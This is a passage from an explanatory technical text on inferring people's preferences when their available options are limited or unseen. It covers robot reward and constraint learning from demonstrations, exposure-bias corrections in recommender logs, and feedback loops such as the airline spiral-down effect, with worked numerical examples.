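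The peanut case is a counterexample to the advice to err towards a large set, because the robot assumed two packets when the shopper saw only one. The mistake belongs to class B2, but the usual protection is missing because she had no worse option to turn down. If she likes value, the robot wrongly becomes more confident that she likes flashy packets. Making the set even larger hardly helps. Suppose the robot also assumes a third packet, dull and poor value, that ranks one unit below the flashy packet for someone who likes value and level with the plain one for someone who likes flashy packets. The probability of "likes flashy" falls only from 0.88 to 0.87.

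*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person's best attempt still spills most of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

They argue that if people always choose the best option they have, a person's choice beats everything else in their real choice set, and so also beats everything else in any subset that the robot assumes. The robot therefore never rules out the true reward by assuming too small a set. At worst, its set contains only the demonstration and it learns nothing, as in the peanut case, where the probability stays at 0.50. If the set is too large, it may include a better option that the person didn't have, and the robot will then rule out the true reward.

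They also proved that larger sets make the robot overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that larger sets usually made it less confident. The proof assumes the robot treats every choice as perfect. Under the Boltzmann rule, extra options can also weaken the evidence, as the third packet did.

People try to give good demonstrations, so a robot may not see the limits of their skill just by watching. If someone can either tilt the mug or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing it flipped at least once in 50 attempts is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates alternatives by adding noise to each demonstration, or by computing what would have happened with fewer or steadier joystick movements. They tested it with ten students on three tasks that the controls made impossible to do properly. It estimated the intended reward more accurately than a robot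 that assumed people could do anything.

This method assumes that people do their best with the options they have, which is not always true. Someone who deliberately tilts the cup to pour out half the coffee will still spill less than they would with a clumsier version of the same movement, so the robot has little reason to think that they wanted to pour. A small choice set can also discard evidence, because a shopper who compared both packets and chose the flashy one revealed something about her taste. When the choice set is uncertain, assigning probabilities to several possible sets, as in the calculation that produced 0.63, avoids committing to either error.

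### Learning the limits themselves

A robot can also try to infer what a person could not or must not do. Such a limit is a constraint. A driver may stay below 100 km/h because of the law, for example, and accelerate slowly because of a weak engine. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward R and look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. For a trajectory ξ and a set of constraints K,

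P(ξ | K) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(K) if ξ is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Z(K) is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed trajectories. A new constraint removes terms from this sum, which makes every remaining trajectory more likely.

Suppose a woman crosses a town square each morning, and exp(R) is 6 for walking straight across, 3 for going round the left side and 1 for going round the right. If all three routes are open, she should walk straight across on 60% of mornings. The probability that she never does so in ten mornings is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. If the straight route is closed, Z falls from 10 to 4, and the same ten walks round the sides become about 9,500 times as likely.

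If there is also a back alley with a value of 0.1, she probably won't use it in ten mornings either. But assuming that the alley alone was unavailable makes the ten walks only about 10% more likely, because she would hardly ever have taken it. An unused option is good evidence of a constraint only if the person would otherwise have used it.

Forbidding every action that nobody took always gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stop when the improvement becomes small. On a simulated map with 100 demonstrations, this procedure missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would have taken people away from their destination. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, it inferred many constraints that did not exist.

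They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a floor. They first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then applied their method to walks with an obstacle in the way. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free squares as blocked.

Because Scobee and Sastry kept the reward fixed between the two sets of walks, their method could attribute the change in behaviour only to new constraints. If the volunteers had come to dislike the middle of the room, the method would still have inferred an obstacle there. An analyst who instead fixed the constraints and estimated a new reward would have inferred a new dislike.

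Researchers now call this field inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field's methods usually assume the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Recent work still assumes this. For example, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) infer how safe each situation is from demonstrations with observable rewards.

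Some methods do not need a known reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes one that learns a single reward and splits it into a task part and a part that penalises breaking the constraints. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, compare people who want different things but obey the same rules, such as drivers who take different routes through a junction.

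Their method relies on the fact that a mixture of safe behaviours is also safe when the limits apply to averages. If two drivers both keep within a limit on average speed, someone who copies one of them on weekdays and the other at weekends also keeps within it, whatever the limit is. The robot searches these mixtures for the best way to do its own task. Lindner and colleagues proved that any behaviour outside the mixtures might break some set of constraints that fits the demonstrations, so the robot avoids it without having to decide whether it was forbidden or just unpopular. The mixtures are guaranteed to be safe only if every demonstration is safe, and the robot may be far too cautious if it has seen only a few kinds of driver.

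### A constraint or a strong dislike?

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a constraint and a dislike predict the same behaviour. The shortest path to a destination earns 10 points and passes through a certain place. A detour earns 9. A person who always takes the detour may be unable to enter that place, or may dislike it by more than 1 point. If the person always takes the best available option, observing more walks will not distinguish between these explanations.

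The two explanations predict different choices once the detour earns fewer points. Suppose going through the place earns 10 points, disliking it takes away 1.5, and the detour now earns only 8. Someone who merely dislikes the place will go through it, because 8.5 is more than 8, while someone who cannot enter will still take the detour.

Choices with some randomness are more informative. If the person follows the logit rule with β equal to 1 and has a dislike of 1.5 points, they would still go through the place on 38% of walks, so the chance of 20 detours in a row would be below 1 in 10,000. With a dislike of 5 points, that chance would be about 70%. A record with no visits therefore sets a minimum on the dislike but no maximum, and a constraint has the same effect as an infinitely strong dislike.

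Comparing people with different goals can help to distinguish a constraint from a dislike. Suppose company rules let delivery riders use the motorway on no more than half their days. The motorway is worth 1 point a day to one rider and 3 to another, and both use it on exactly half their days. To explain this by dislike, an analyst must give the first rider a dislike of exactly 1 and the second a dislike of exactly 3, so that each is indifferent between using the motorway and avoiding it. Lindner and colleagues proved that, in general, there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of two people who share a constraint.

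The penalty also may not stop a robot from breaking the rule. If the penalty exactly cancels the motorway's value, using the motorway every day is as good for the robot as using it on half the days.

In simpler cases, treating a constraint as a dislike works well. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, reduces constraint inference to ordinary reward inference. In a companion post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, Hugessen describes the two as equivalent for a broad class of constraints and reports that the simpler method matched or beat more complicated ones in simulation. But Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simpler method's learned penalty may no longer be enough to keep a robot safe when it moves to a new environment.

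### When the limits change

A learned constraint can also fail in a new environment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods for inferring constraints from behaviour actually learn a backward reachable tube, which is the set of situations from which failure is unavoidable. A careful off-road driver avoids a slope where the vehicle would flip over, and also every place from which it could no longer stop before the slope. The size of that area depends on the vehicle's brakes. A robot that learns the area as a fixed constraint will be too cautious in a vehicle with better brakes and not cautious enough in one with worse brakes.

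We cannot infer from people's behaviour how rewarding they find options that made no difference or that nobody could reach. If the canteen is locked, watching an office worker will not show how much she wants to eat there. A robot could assign the canteen any value and still predict her behaviour perfectly until it is unlocked.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example, which works like watching a passenger who wants the upper floor use two different two-floor lifts. In the first lift the buttons do nothing, so she presses them at random. In the second they have a very slight effect, and only on the lower floor. The hypothesis that she wants the lower floor fits her behaviour perfectly in the first lift and almost perfectly in the second. Unlimited data would be enough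 to reject it, but with a realistic number of demonstrations a robot can easily accept it, and will then take her to the wrong floor in a lift with working buttons.

Watching a person in several environments helps because their behaviour in one can reveal something that their behaviour in another does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward inferred from two environments transfers to any other, provided that the two differ enough and the reward explains the behaviour in both accurately enough. A single environment can be enough if the new one is only slightly different.

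In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose the environment for each demonstration. It picks the one where a demonstration should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. One test used 100 random mazes, each with the same three rewarded squares. The robot did as well with 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

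The robot often chose mazes with no open path to any reward. In these, the simulated person wandered evenly among the squares within reach, which showed that none of those squares was better than the others. The robot can therefore still learn from a person who cannot get what they want, as long as it knows where the walls are.

They also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments the robot had never seen. When the training environments all differed to a similar degree, a reward learned in just one of them had a worst-case loss about six times that of a reward learned in environments the robot chose. Some error remains if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments revealed, and more demonstrations in those same environments cannot remove it.

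All these results assume that the person wants the same things in every environment. If the demonstrations with the door locked were recorded in January and those with it open in December, the robot will treat any change in taste in between as information about a single reward. Collecting both sets in the same week makes such a change less likely, and locking the door again at the end would show whether the person still behaves as they did when it was first locked.

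## Correcting recommender data for what users were shown

A streaming service chooses which items to show, so it can record every item it displayed and, if it chose partly at random, the probability of displaying each one. A robot, by contrast, usually has to infer which options a person had.

Suppose a service has 100 jazz tracks and 100 folk tracks, and a user would click half of each if the service showed them all. In January it shows the user 90 jazz tracks and 10 folk tracks. The user clicks 45 jazz and 5 folk, and so appears to like jazz nine times as much. In February the service shows only 2 folk tracks. Folk clicks fall to 1, which looks like lost interest, although the user's taste has not changed.

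The January log has no click for 95 of the folk tracks. The user turned down five of them and never saw the other 90. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, describe showing an item to a user as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial. The service wants to know how the user would respond to each item if it appeared, but the log records responses only to the items that did.

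### Position and self-selection

Position bias means the chance of choosing an option depends on where it appears in the list. Suppose the service puts folk tracks near the bottom, where the user reads only 40% of the entries. Of ten folk tracks on display, the user notices four and clicks two. The service now needs the probability that the user noticed a track, which is the 0.1 chance that it was shown times the 0.4 chance that the user noticed it once shown, or 0.04. A service can measure the effect of position by shuffling the list for some users, as Expedia did with hotels.

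The design of the screen also affects how to interpret users' behavior. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two screens in the Chinese video app Kuaishou. One shows two columns of thumbnails, so a user may have overlooked a video they did not click. The other automatically plays one video at a time, and the main sign of interest is how long the user watches.

Ratings have a further bias, because users decide what to rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) studied listeners to Yahoo!'s online radio service. Of the 5,400 listeners in its main analysis, 65% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The share who said they very often rate a song was 94% for songs they love, 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about.

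Each listener then rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs the same listeners had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so stricter rating does not explain the gap. The gap comes partly from listeners choosing which songs to rate and partly from what the service had played them, because they could steer their stations towards music they liked.

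In 2009 Marlin and Zemel extended this work from predicting ratings to ranking items. Both studies jointly modelled people's opinions and the process that hides them, which makes the models complicated. A simpler approach, long familiar from survey sampling, treats the two separately.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Let cᵢ be 1 if the user would click track i on seeing it, and 0 otherwise. Let oᵢ be 1 if the service shows the track, which happens with propensity pᵢ. The log contains only the product oᵢcᵢ. Dividing this by the propensity gives the right answer on average:

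E[oᵢcᵢ / pᵢ] = pᵢcᵢ / pᵢ = cᵢ

Adding up oᵢcᵢ/pᵢ over all tracks therefore estimates how many the user would click if the service showed everything. In January this gives 45/0.9 = 50 for jazz and 5/0.1 = 50 for folk. Each folk click counts ten times because the service showed only one folk track in ten. In February the estimate for folk is still 1/0.02 = 50, so the apparent loss of interest disappears.

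*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) applies the same short proof to a model's prediction errors, which matter when researchers train or test a recommender. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, introduced the method for filling in tables of users' ratings. To test it, they took film ratings from 944 users and used a model to fill in the missing ones, which gave them a complete table to treat as the truth. They then revealed about 5% of the table, making a four- or five-star rating 64 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating.

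They compared two flawed sets of predictions. One gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films.

| Average error, in stars | One-star films predicted as five | Four-star films predicted as five |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Simple average of revealed ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Weighted by inverse propensity | 0.102 | 0.026 |

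The simple average put the worse predictions first because few one-star ratings were there to expose their mistakes.

The proof assumes that a user's response to one track does not depend on what else is on the screen. That assumption fails if the user picks a single track from each list, because showing more jazz then takes clicks from folk, just as one loaf took sales from another in the bakery. In that case, one can use the logit rule with only the displayed options in the denominator. In *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops*, Çapan, Bozal and colleagues (2020) simulated a user who was shown two of five options at a time and chose between them. When one middling option appeared every time, a model that ignored the displays overestimated how much the user liked it, while a model that took them into account did not.

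### Rare exposure and zero exposure

The February estimate of 50 was partly luck. If the service picks two folk tracks at random, there is about a one in four chance that the user would click neither, giving an estimate of 0, and the same chance that they would click both, giving an estimate of 100.

| Tracks shown out of 100 | Typical error of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1.7 |
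| 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 35 |

A monthly estimate with an error of 35 tracks is too imprecise to show whether one user's interest in folk has halved from 50 tracks to 25. Averaging over 100 similar users reduces the error to 3.5 tracks, which is small enough to detect such a fall in the group's average but not to identify which users changed.

Schnabel and colleagues also used a self-normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of items. It introduces a small bias but helps when chance affects how many items appear. Suppose each of 100 folk tracks has a 0.1 chance of appearing, and 14 appear instead of the expected 10. If the user clicks seven, the plain estimate is 7/0.1 = 70 tracks, or 70%, while the self-normalised estimate is 7 out of 14, or 50%.

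Another remedy is to set a minimum propensity. If the service treats every propensity below 0.1 as 0.1, the error in February falls from 35 to 7, but the average estimate also falls from 50 to 10. This brings back the false drop that the weighting had removed, so it is a poor choice for an analyst looking for changes in taste.

If the service shows no folk, there are no clicks to weight, and the user might like every folk track or none. Schnabel and colleagues therefore require every item to have some chance of appearing. A system that always shows only the items with the highest predicted scores fails this requirement, however many users it has.

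### Where propensities come from

When a service chooses items at random with probabilities it has set itself, it knows the propensities. When users choose what to watch or rate, researchers have to estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues describe two methods. One needs a small random sample of ratings and uses Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | rating) = P(rating | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating)

Suppose users volunteer ratings for 2% of songs. If five-star ratings make up 20% of these but only 5% of ratings in a random sample, users have an 8% chance of rating a song they would give five stars (0.20 × 0.02 / 0.05). The other method needs no random sample. It fits a logistic regression that uses recorded facts, such as a shopper's age and whether the shop promoted the item, to predict which ratings exist.

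Many researchers use an item's number of interactions to estimate how often it was shown. In *DPR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that this is a mistake once earlier recommendations have influenced those numbers. This method can also erase real preferences. If a user sees equal amounts of folk and jazz and clicks 60 folk tracks and 30 jazz tracks, dividing each genre's clicks by its share of all clicks makes the two look equally popular.

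In *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021) try to learn exposure and liking together from citation data. In their example, a machine-learning researcher sees 90% of machine-learning papers and 60% of physics papers, and cites 80% of the papers they see in each field. The observed citation rates are therefore 72% and 48%. But the physics rate would also be 48% if the researcher saw 80% of physics papers and cited 60% of those. The likelihood of the data depends only on the product of exposure and liking, so separating the two requires further assumptions about what determines each.

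Propensity estimates need not be perfect. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting with poor estimates was never worse than no weighting. But underestimates are the main danger. Gupta and colleagues show that, under some simplifications, weighting reduces bias if each estimated propensity is above p/(2 − p), where p is the true propensity. For folk in January, this limit is about 0.053. If the service used 0.05, it would estimate 5/0.05 = 100, which is further from the truth than the raw count of 5.

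### Hidden causes of exposure

An estimate can be wrong even when the propensities are right on average. Suppose a friend sends the user links to folk tracks, and the log does not record this. The friend knows the user's taste, so each of the 50 folk tracks the user would click has a 0.16 chance of appearing, and each of the other 50 has a 0.04 chance. The average is still 0.1. On average, the user sees eight tracks they would click and two they wouldn't. Dividing the eight clicks by 0.1 gives an estimate of 80 tracks the user would click, instead of 50.

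If the friend stops sending links and the service replaces them with random folk tracks, the estimate falls from 80 to 50. The analyst will report a change in taste, even though the number of folk tracks shown stayed the same.

Some methods assume a limit on how far the true propensities can be from the estimated ones, and train the recommender for the worst case within that limit. The right limit cannot be determined from the log, as with the one Chen and colleagues used for hidden forecasts in shops. *PUID* sets a separate limit for each user-item pair, assuming that hidden causes are weak where recorded features predict exposure well. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since links from a friend may matter most for users whose other exposure is easy to predict.

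### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust methods reduce the reliance on propensities by adding a second model, which guesses how the user would respond to each item. The estimate starts from the guesses, ĉ, and uses the observed responses to correct them:

estimate = Σ [ĉᵢ + oᵢ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ) / pᵢ]

Suppose the model predicts that the user would click each folk track with probability 0.4, for a total of 40 clicks. On the ten tracks shown in January, it predicts four clicks and the user makes five. Dividing the extra click by 0.1 gives 10, and adding that to 40 gives the correct total of 50.

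The method is called doubly robust because either model can be wrong as long as the other is right. With the correct guess of 0.5, the user's five clicks match the prediction and there is no error to correct, so a wrong propensity doesn't change the estimate. If the guess is 0.4 and the service also mistakes the propensity for 0.2, the estimate is 45 instead of 50.

Good guesses also reduce noise, but only if they distinguish between tracks. With a guess of 0.4 for every folk track, the February estimate can still be 0, 50 or 100. If the model instead guesses 0.9 for the tracks the user would click and 0.1 for the rest, the estimate can only be 40, 50 or 60. When the service shows no folk, there is no data to correct the guesses, so the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

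A hidden cause of exposure can make both parts fail. In the example of the friend's links, the user clicks 80% of the folk tracks that appear. A model trained on those clicks will predict 0.8 for every folk track, and the correction will be zero. The doubly robust estimate is then 80, the same wrong answer as before.

### Tests with randomly chosen items

To test a correction, researchers need to know how users respond to items that neither the users nor the system selected. Several public data sets include such responses alongside ordinary data.

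| Data set | Responses to random items | Ordinary responses | Times recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 54,000 song ratings by 5,400 listeners | 311,704 | No |
| Coat | 4,640 coat ratings by 290 shoppers | 6,960 | No |
| Open Bandit | 2.7 million displays of 80 items | 24 million | Yes, but with no user identities |
| KuaiRand | 1.2 million displays of 7,583 videos to 27,285 users | 322 million | Yes |

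Yahoo! R3 comes from the study by Marlin and colleagues. Schnabel and colleagues trained models on its volunteered ratings and tested them on its ratings of randomly selected items. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, so the typical error fell from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. On Coat, a dataset they collected themselves, weighting reduced the mean squared error much less, from 1.202 to 1.093.

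One reason for the difference may be that the researchers estimated the Yahoo! propensities using Bayes' rule and 5% of the random ratings. This gave the corrected model information about how people rate random songs that the uncorrected model lacked. For Coat, they used logistic regression and no random ratings.

More recent results on Yahoo! R3 show smaller improvements. In 2026 *PUID* measured how often a model ranked a song that a listener liked above one they disliked, where guessing would score 0.5. The uncorrected model scored 0.587, inverse propensity weighting 0.593 and a doubly robust model 0.613. Adding *PUID*'s limits on hidden causes raised the doubly robust score to 0.618, while an earlier method with a single limit for everyone lowered it to 0.609. Much of Schnabel and colleagues' large improvement probably came from lowering predicted ratings for songs in general, which reduces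 the error in predicted star ratings but does not help identify which songs a particular listener prefers.

KuaiRand comes closer to normal use. For two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou sometimes replaced one of the videos it recommended to certain users with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The users did not know about the experiment. Researchers can use the results to test a model on videos that the app would not have picked. Because the times are known, they can also compare reactions to random videos on different dates.

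The sample probably overrepresents heavy users, because Gao and colleagues began with over 200,000 users and kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos. Those who remained saw about 43 random videos each, which is too few to follow one person's taste in something as specific as folk music.

KuaiRec, an earlier data set from the same app, needs more caution. *PUID* describes KuaiRec's test data as randomised, but Gao and colleagues, several of whom also built KuaiRec, say that these data include every user's response to every video. They warn that such a complete set can favour popular videos.

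### When preferences change during the log

Standard corrections estimate one fixed preference for each user and item, so they can go wrong when tastes change. Suppose a user would click 80 of 100 folk tracks in January if shown them all, but only 20 in February. The service shows 40 of the tracks in January and 10 in February, and the user clicks 32 and 2. If the service pools the months and divides the 34 clicks by the average propensity of 0.25, it estimates 136 clicks, or 68 a month, when the true average is 50. The estimate is too high because the service showed most of the tracks while the user still liked folk.

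*It Is Different When Items Are Older* (Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2021) uses a similar two-period example to prove that fixed propensities give biased results when preferences and exposure both change. Its remedy is a separate propensity for each period. In the folk example, this gives the correct values of 32/0.4 = 80 for January and 2/0.1 = 20 for February. If the service had shown 25 folk tracks each month, the pooled average would also have been correct, but it would still have hidden the change.

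Huang and colleagues looked for changes in preference in 100,836 film ratings from the website MovieLens. A model that took account of a film's age predicted the recorded ratings barely better than one that did not, with mean squared errors of 0.750 and 0.755. After weighting, the errors were 1.07 and 1.29, a much wider gap. The researchers suggest that people watch old films mainly when they expect to enjoy them. Ratings of old films could then stay high even if most users would like them less, and the change in preference would be missed. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to estimate the propensities and had no ratings of randomly chosen films to check them against.

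MovieLens data also contain what looks like a false change in preference. The site asks new users to rate 15 films before it personalises their recommendations. In *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) found that average ratings jump at the sixteenth film and then gradually decline. An analyst who treated ratings as a direct measure of taste would conclude that users suddenly came to like films more and then slowly lost interest. Pan and colleagues attribute the jump to personalisation, and suspect that ratings then fall because the site recommends its best matches first. Their method re-estimates the propensities after each rating.

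Estimating period by period leaves less data for each estimate. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026) addresses this problem in software that tracks what a student knows. It argues that standard doubly robust methods can produce noisy corrections and errors that build up over time when knowledge is changing, and it adds an assumption that change is smooth. This assumption steadies the estimates but may blur a sudden change.

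Corrected data can also be a poor guide to the future. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) trained recommenders on a month of KuaiRec logs and estimated how well they would perform the following month. They measured performance as the time users spent watching a video divided by the video's length.

| Method | Average score over ten runs | Standard deviation |
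|---|---|---|
| Plain regression, no correction | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Shimizu and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 0.63 |

Both standard corrections did worse than no correction. Shimizu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that nothing changes, although noisy weights may also have contributed. Their method gives extra weight to past data from comparable times, such as the same day of the week. Its advantage over plain regression is small compared with the variation between runs.

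Matching times in this way works for patterns that repeat, such as different listening habits at weekends. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out that if changes are arbitrary, past data may not support any useful prediction. For example, a log of earlier weekends cannot show that a user is about to stop listening to folk permanently.

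## When the system's decisions hide or change preferences

A streaming service uses one month's log to decide what to show the next month, so misreading the log also affects the data it collects later. Shops and airlines do the same when they plan from past sales. This loop can hide preferences that have stayed the same, and it can also change them.

### Ordering what sold last month

A grocer's customers want 2 kg of cherries on half of all days and 4 kg on the other half, an average of 3 kg. In the first month he puts out 4 kg a day, which is always enough. From then on, he sets each month's daily stock to the previous month's average daily sales.

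| Month | Daily stock (kg) | Sales on a quiet day | Sales on a busy day | Average sales | Average demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.125 | 3 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The gap between his stock and 2 kg halves every month. Average sales eventually fall by a third, although customers want cherries as much as before. Meanwhile, his forecasts seem to improve. In the limit, he correctly predicts sales of 2 kg every day, so checking forecasts against sales will not reveal the problem.

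If he kept stock records, the first month's records would still show that customers wanted more than 2 kg on half of all days. But once his stock has settled at 2 kg, new records contain no information about demand above that amount.

The loop depends on the ordering rule. Suppose he instead orders enough to cover sales on three-quarters of the previous month's days. If he starts from 4 kg, he keeps ordering 4 kg. If he starts from 3 kg, he sees sales of 2 kg and 3 kg, so he keeps ordering 3 kg. This rule stops the fall, but he would discover the missing demand only by ordering more than his sales seem to justify.

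Pedregal and Trapero's simulated shop fell into this kind of loop when it relied on plain sales forecasts. They call the result unrealistic because any manager would correct such forecasts by hand. That is a fair point about one product, but it is less reassuring when a manager has thousands.

### The airline spiral

The grocer has no record of the customers he turns away. An airline can fall into a similar loop even when every customer gets a seat, as Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) showed in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

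Suppose a flight has a full fare and a cheap fare. Flexible travellers will pay the full fare if they must, but buy a cheap ticket if one is available. The airline reserves some seats for full-fare customers and stops selling cheap tickets when only those seats remain. The number of reserved seats is the protection level, ℓ.

Airlines commonly choose ℓ by a rule that Littlewood published in 1972. Selling a seat cheaply earns the fare f₂ for certain. Reserving it earns the higher fare f₁, but only if enough full-fare customers come. The airline should therefore raise ℓ until the two are worth the same:

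f₁ × P(D > ℓ) = f₂, or equivalently P(D ≤ ℓ) = 1 − f₂/f₁

Here D is the demand for full-fare tickets. The rule assumes that D does not depend on ℓ. But a flexible traveller buys a full-fare ticket only when the cheap ones have gone, and ℓ determines how soon that happens.

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis explaining Cooper and colleagues' results, gives an example in which 50 flexible travellers want to fly each time on a plane with 60 seats. The full fare f₁ is 400 and the lower fare f₂ is 100, so the airline reserves enough seats to cover full-fare sales on 1 − f₂/f₁, or three-quarters, of past flights.

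| Flights | Seats reserved | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onward | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On the first flight there are no cheap tickets, and all 50 travellers pay the full fare. The airline concludes that full-fare demand is 50, reserves 50 seats and offers the other ten cheaply. Ten of the travellers buy those, so only 40 pay the full fare. Once three-quarters of the recorded flights have 40 full-fare sales, the airline reserves 40 seats, and the cycle repeats.

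Full-fare sales fell from 50 to 0, even though all 50 travellers would still have paid 400. An analyst who saw the fall might wrongly conclude that travellers had become less willing to pay. Counting lost customers would not help, because the airline never lost any. The airline's mistake was to ignore the choice set and treat sales from flights with many cheap tickets and flights with none as measurements of the same demand.

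In this example, the full-fare demand that the airline records is

ℓ + (number of travellers − number of seats)

until it reaches zero. With 50 travellers and 60 seats, each record is ten below the current protection level, so the level falls. With 60 travellers, the record equals the level and nothing changes. With 70 travellers, an airline that also counts the people it turns away will record ten more than it reserved. Its protection level will then rise until everyone pays the full fare.

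When demand varies at random, the result also depends on the fares. Cooper and colleagues analysed a case in which recorded demand follows a bell curve centred on the current protection level. If the cheap fare is more than half the full fare, Littlewood's rule reserves fewer seats than the estimated average demand. The next record centres on that lower number, and the level spirals down. If the cheap fare is less than half, the level spirals up. Eijken notes that in practice cheap fares are often more than half the full fare.

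Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, describe conditions under which Littlewood's rule works: no travellers are flexible, everyone who wants a cheap ticket arrives before anyone who wants a full-fare one, and the airline counts every full-fare customer, including those it cannot seat. The airline's observations then do not depend on how many seats it reserved.

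They also simulated an airline whose assumptions were wrong. The plane had 100 seats and the fares were 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers wanted only cheap tickets, 50 were flexible and 50 wanted only full-fare tickets, but the airline believed that there were no flexible customers and 75 of each of the other two types. The best protection level was 95, but the airline's beliefs implied 70. When the airline used sales to update the level, the level fell towards zero, the worst possible value, in all ten simulated runs. By a rough calculation, expected revenue is 97 at the best level, 91 at a level of 70 and 70 at a level of zero, so the airline would have lost much less by keeping its wrong beliefs than by updating them.

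Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe forecasting methods that prevent or reverse the spiral by estimating how likely a customer is to pay more when cheap tickets are gone. Eijken simulated one such method, which reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. He also warned against making prevention the goal, since some methods that prevent the spiral earn little revenue.

### Drifting profiles

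In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar loop for films, starting with about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender learned from the ratings and gave every user a list of films. Each simulated user picked some and was more likely to choose films near the top. These went into the user's profile for the next round.

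To measure drift, they compared the mix of genres in each user's profile with the starting mix, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, a profile that goes from half drama and half comedy to 80% drama has a divergence of 0.22. The average divergence grew over the rounds with all three recommenders they tested, including one that simply recommended the most popular films.

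Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in how the system represents users' preferences, not in the preferences themselves. Their simulation could not have shown preferences changing, because the simulated users had no taste in genres, and whether they picked a film depended only on its place in the list. To an analyst who had only the profiles, thousands of people would still appear to be drifting away from their old favourites.

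The profiles also gave the false impression that men's and women's tastes were converging. Men had supplied three-quarters of the original ratings, so the recommenders tended to suggest films that men had rated. Women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users and ended up further from their starting points than men's did.

Some drift would occur even with a good recommender, because the simulation never added the same film to a profile twice. Someone who has seen all the best-known comedies must move on to something else. The simulated recommenders also increasingly favoured popular films in later rounds, which real ones need not do. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, comparing a recommender frozen for 60 days with one that Netflix kept improving. The improvements moved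 recommendations away from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones that suited the viewer better. Both groups had a recommender, so the experiment does not show what people would have watched without one.

### When a campaign reveals hidden demand

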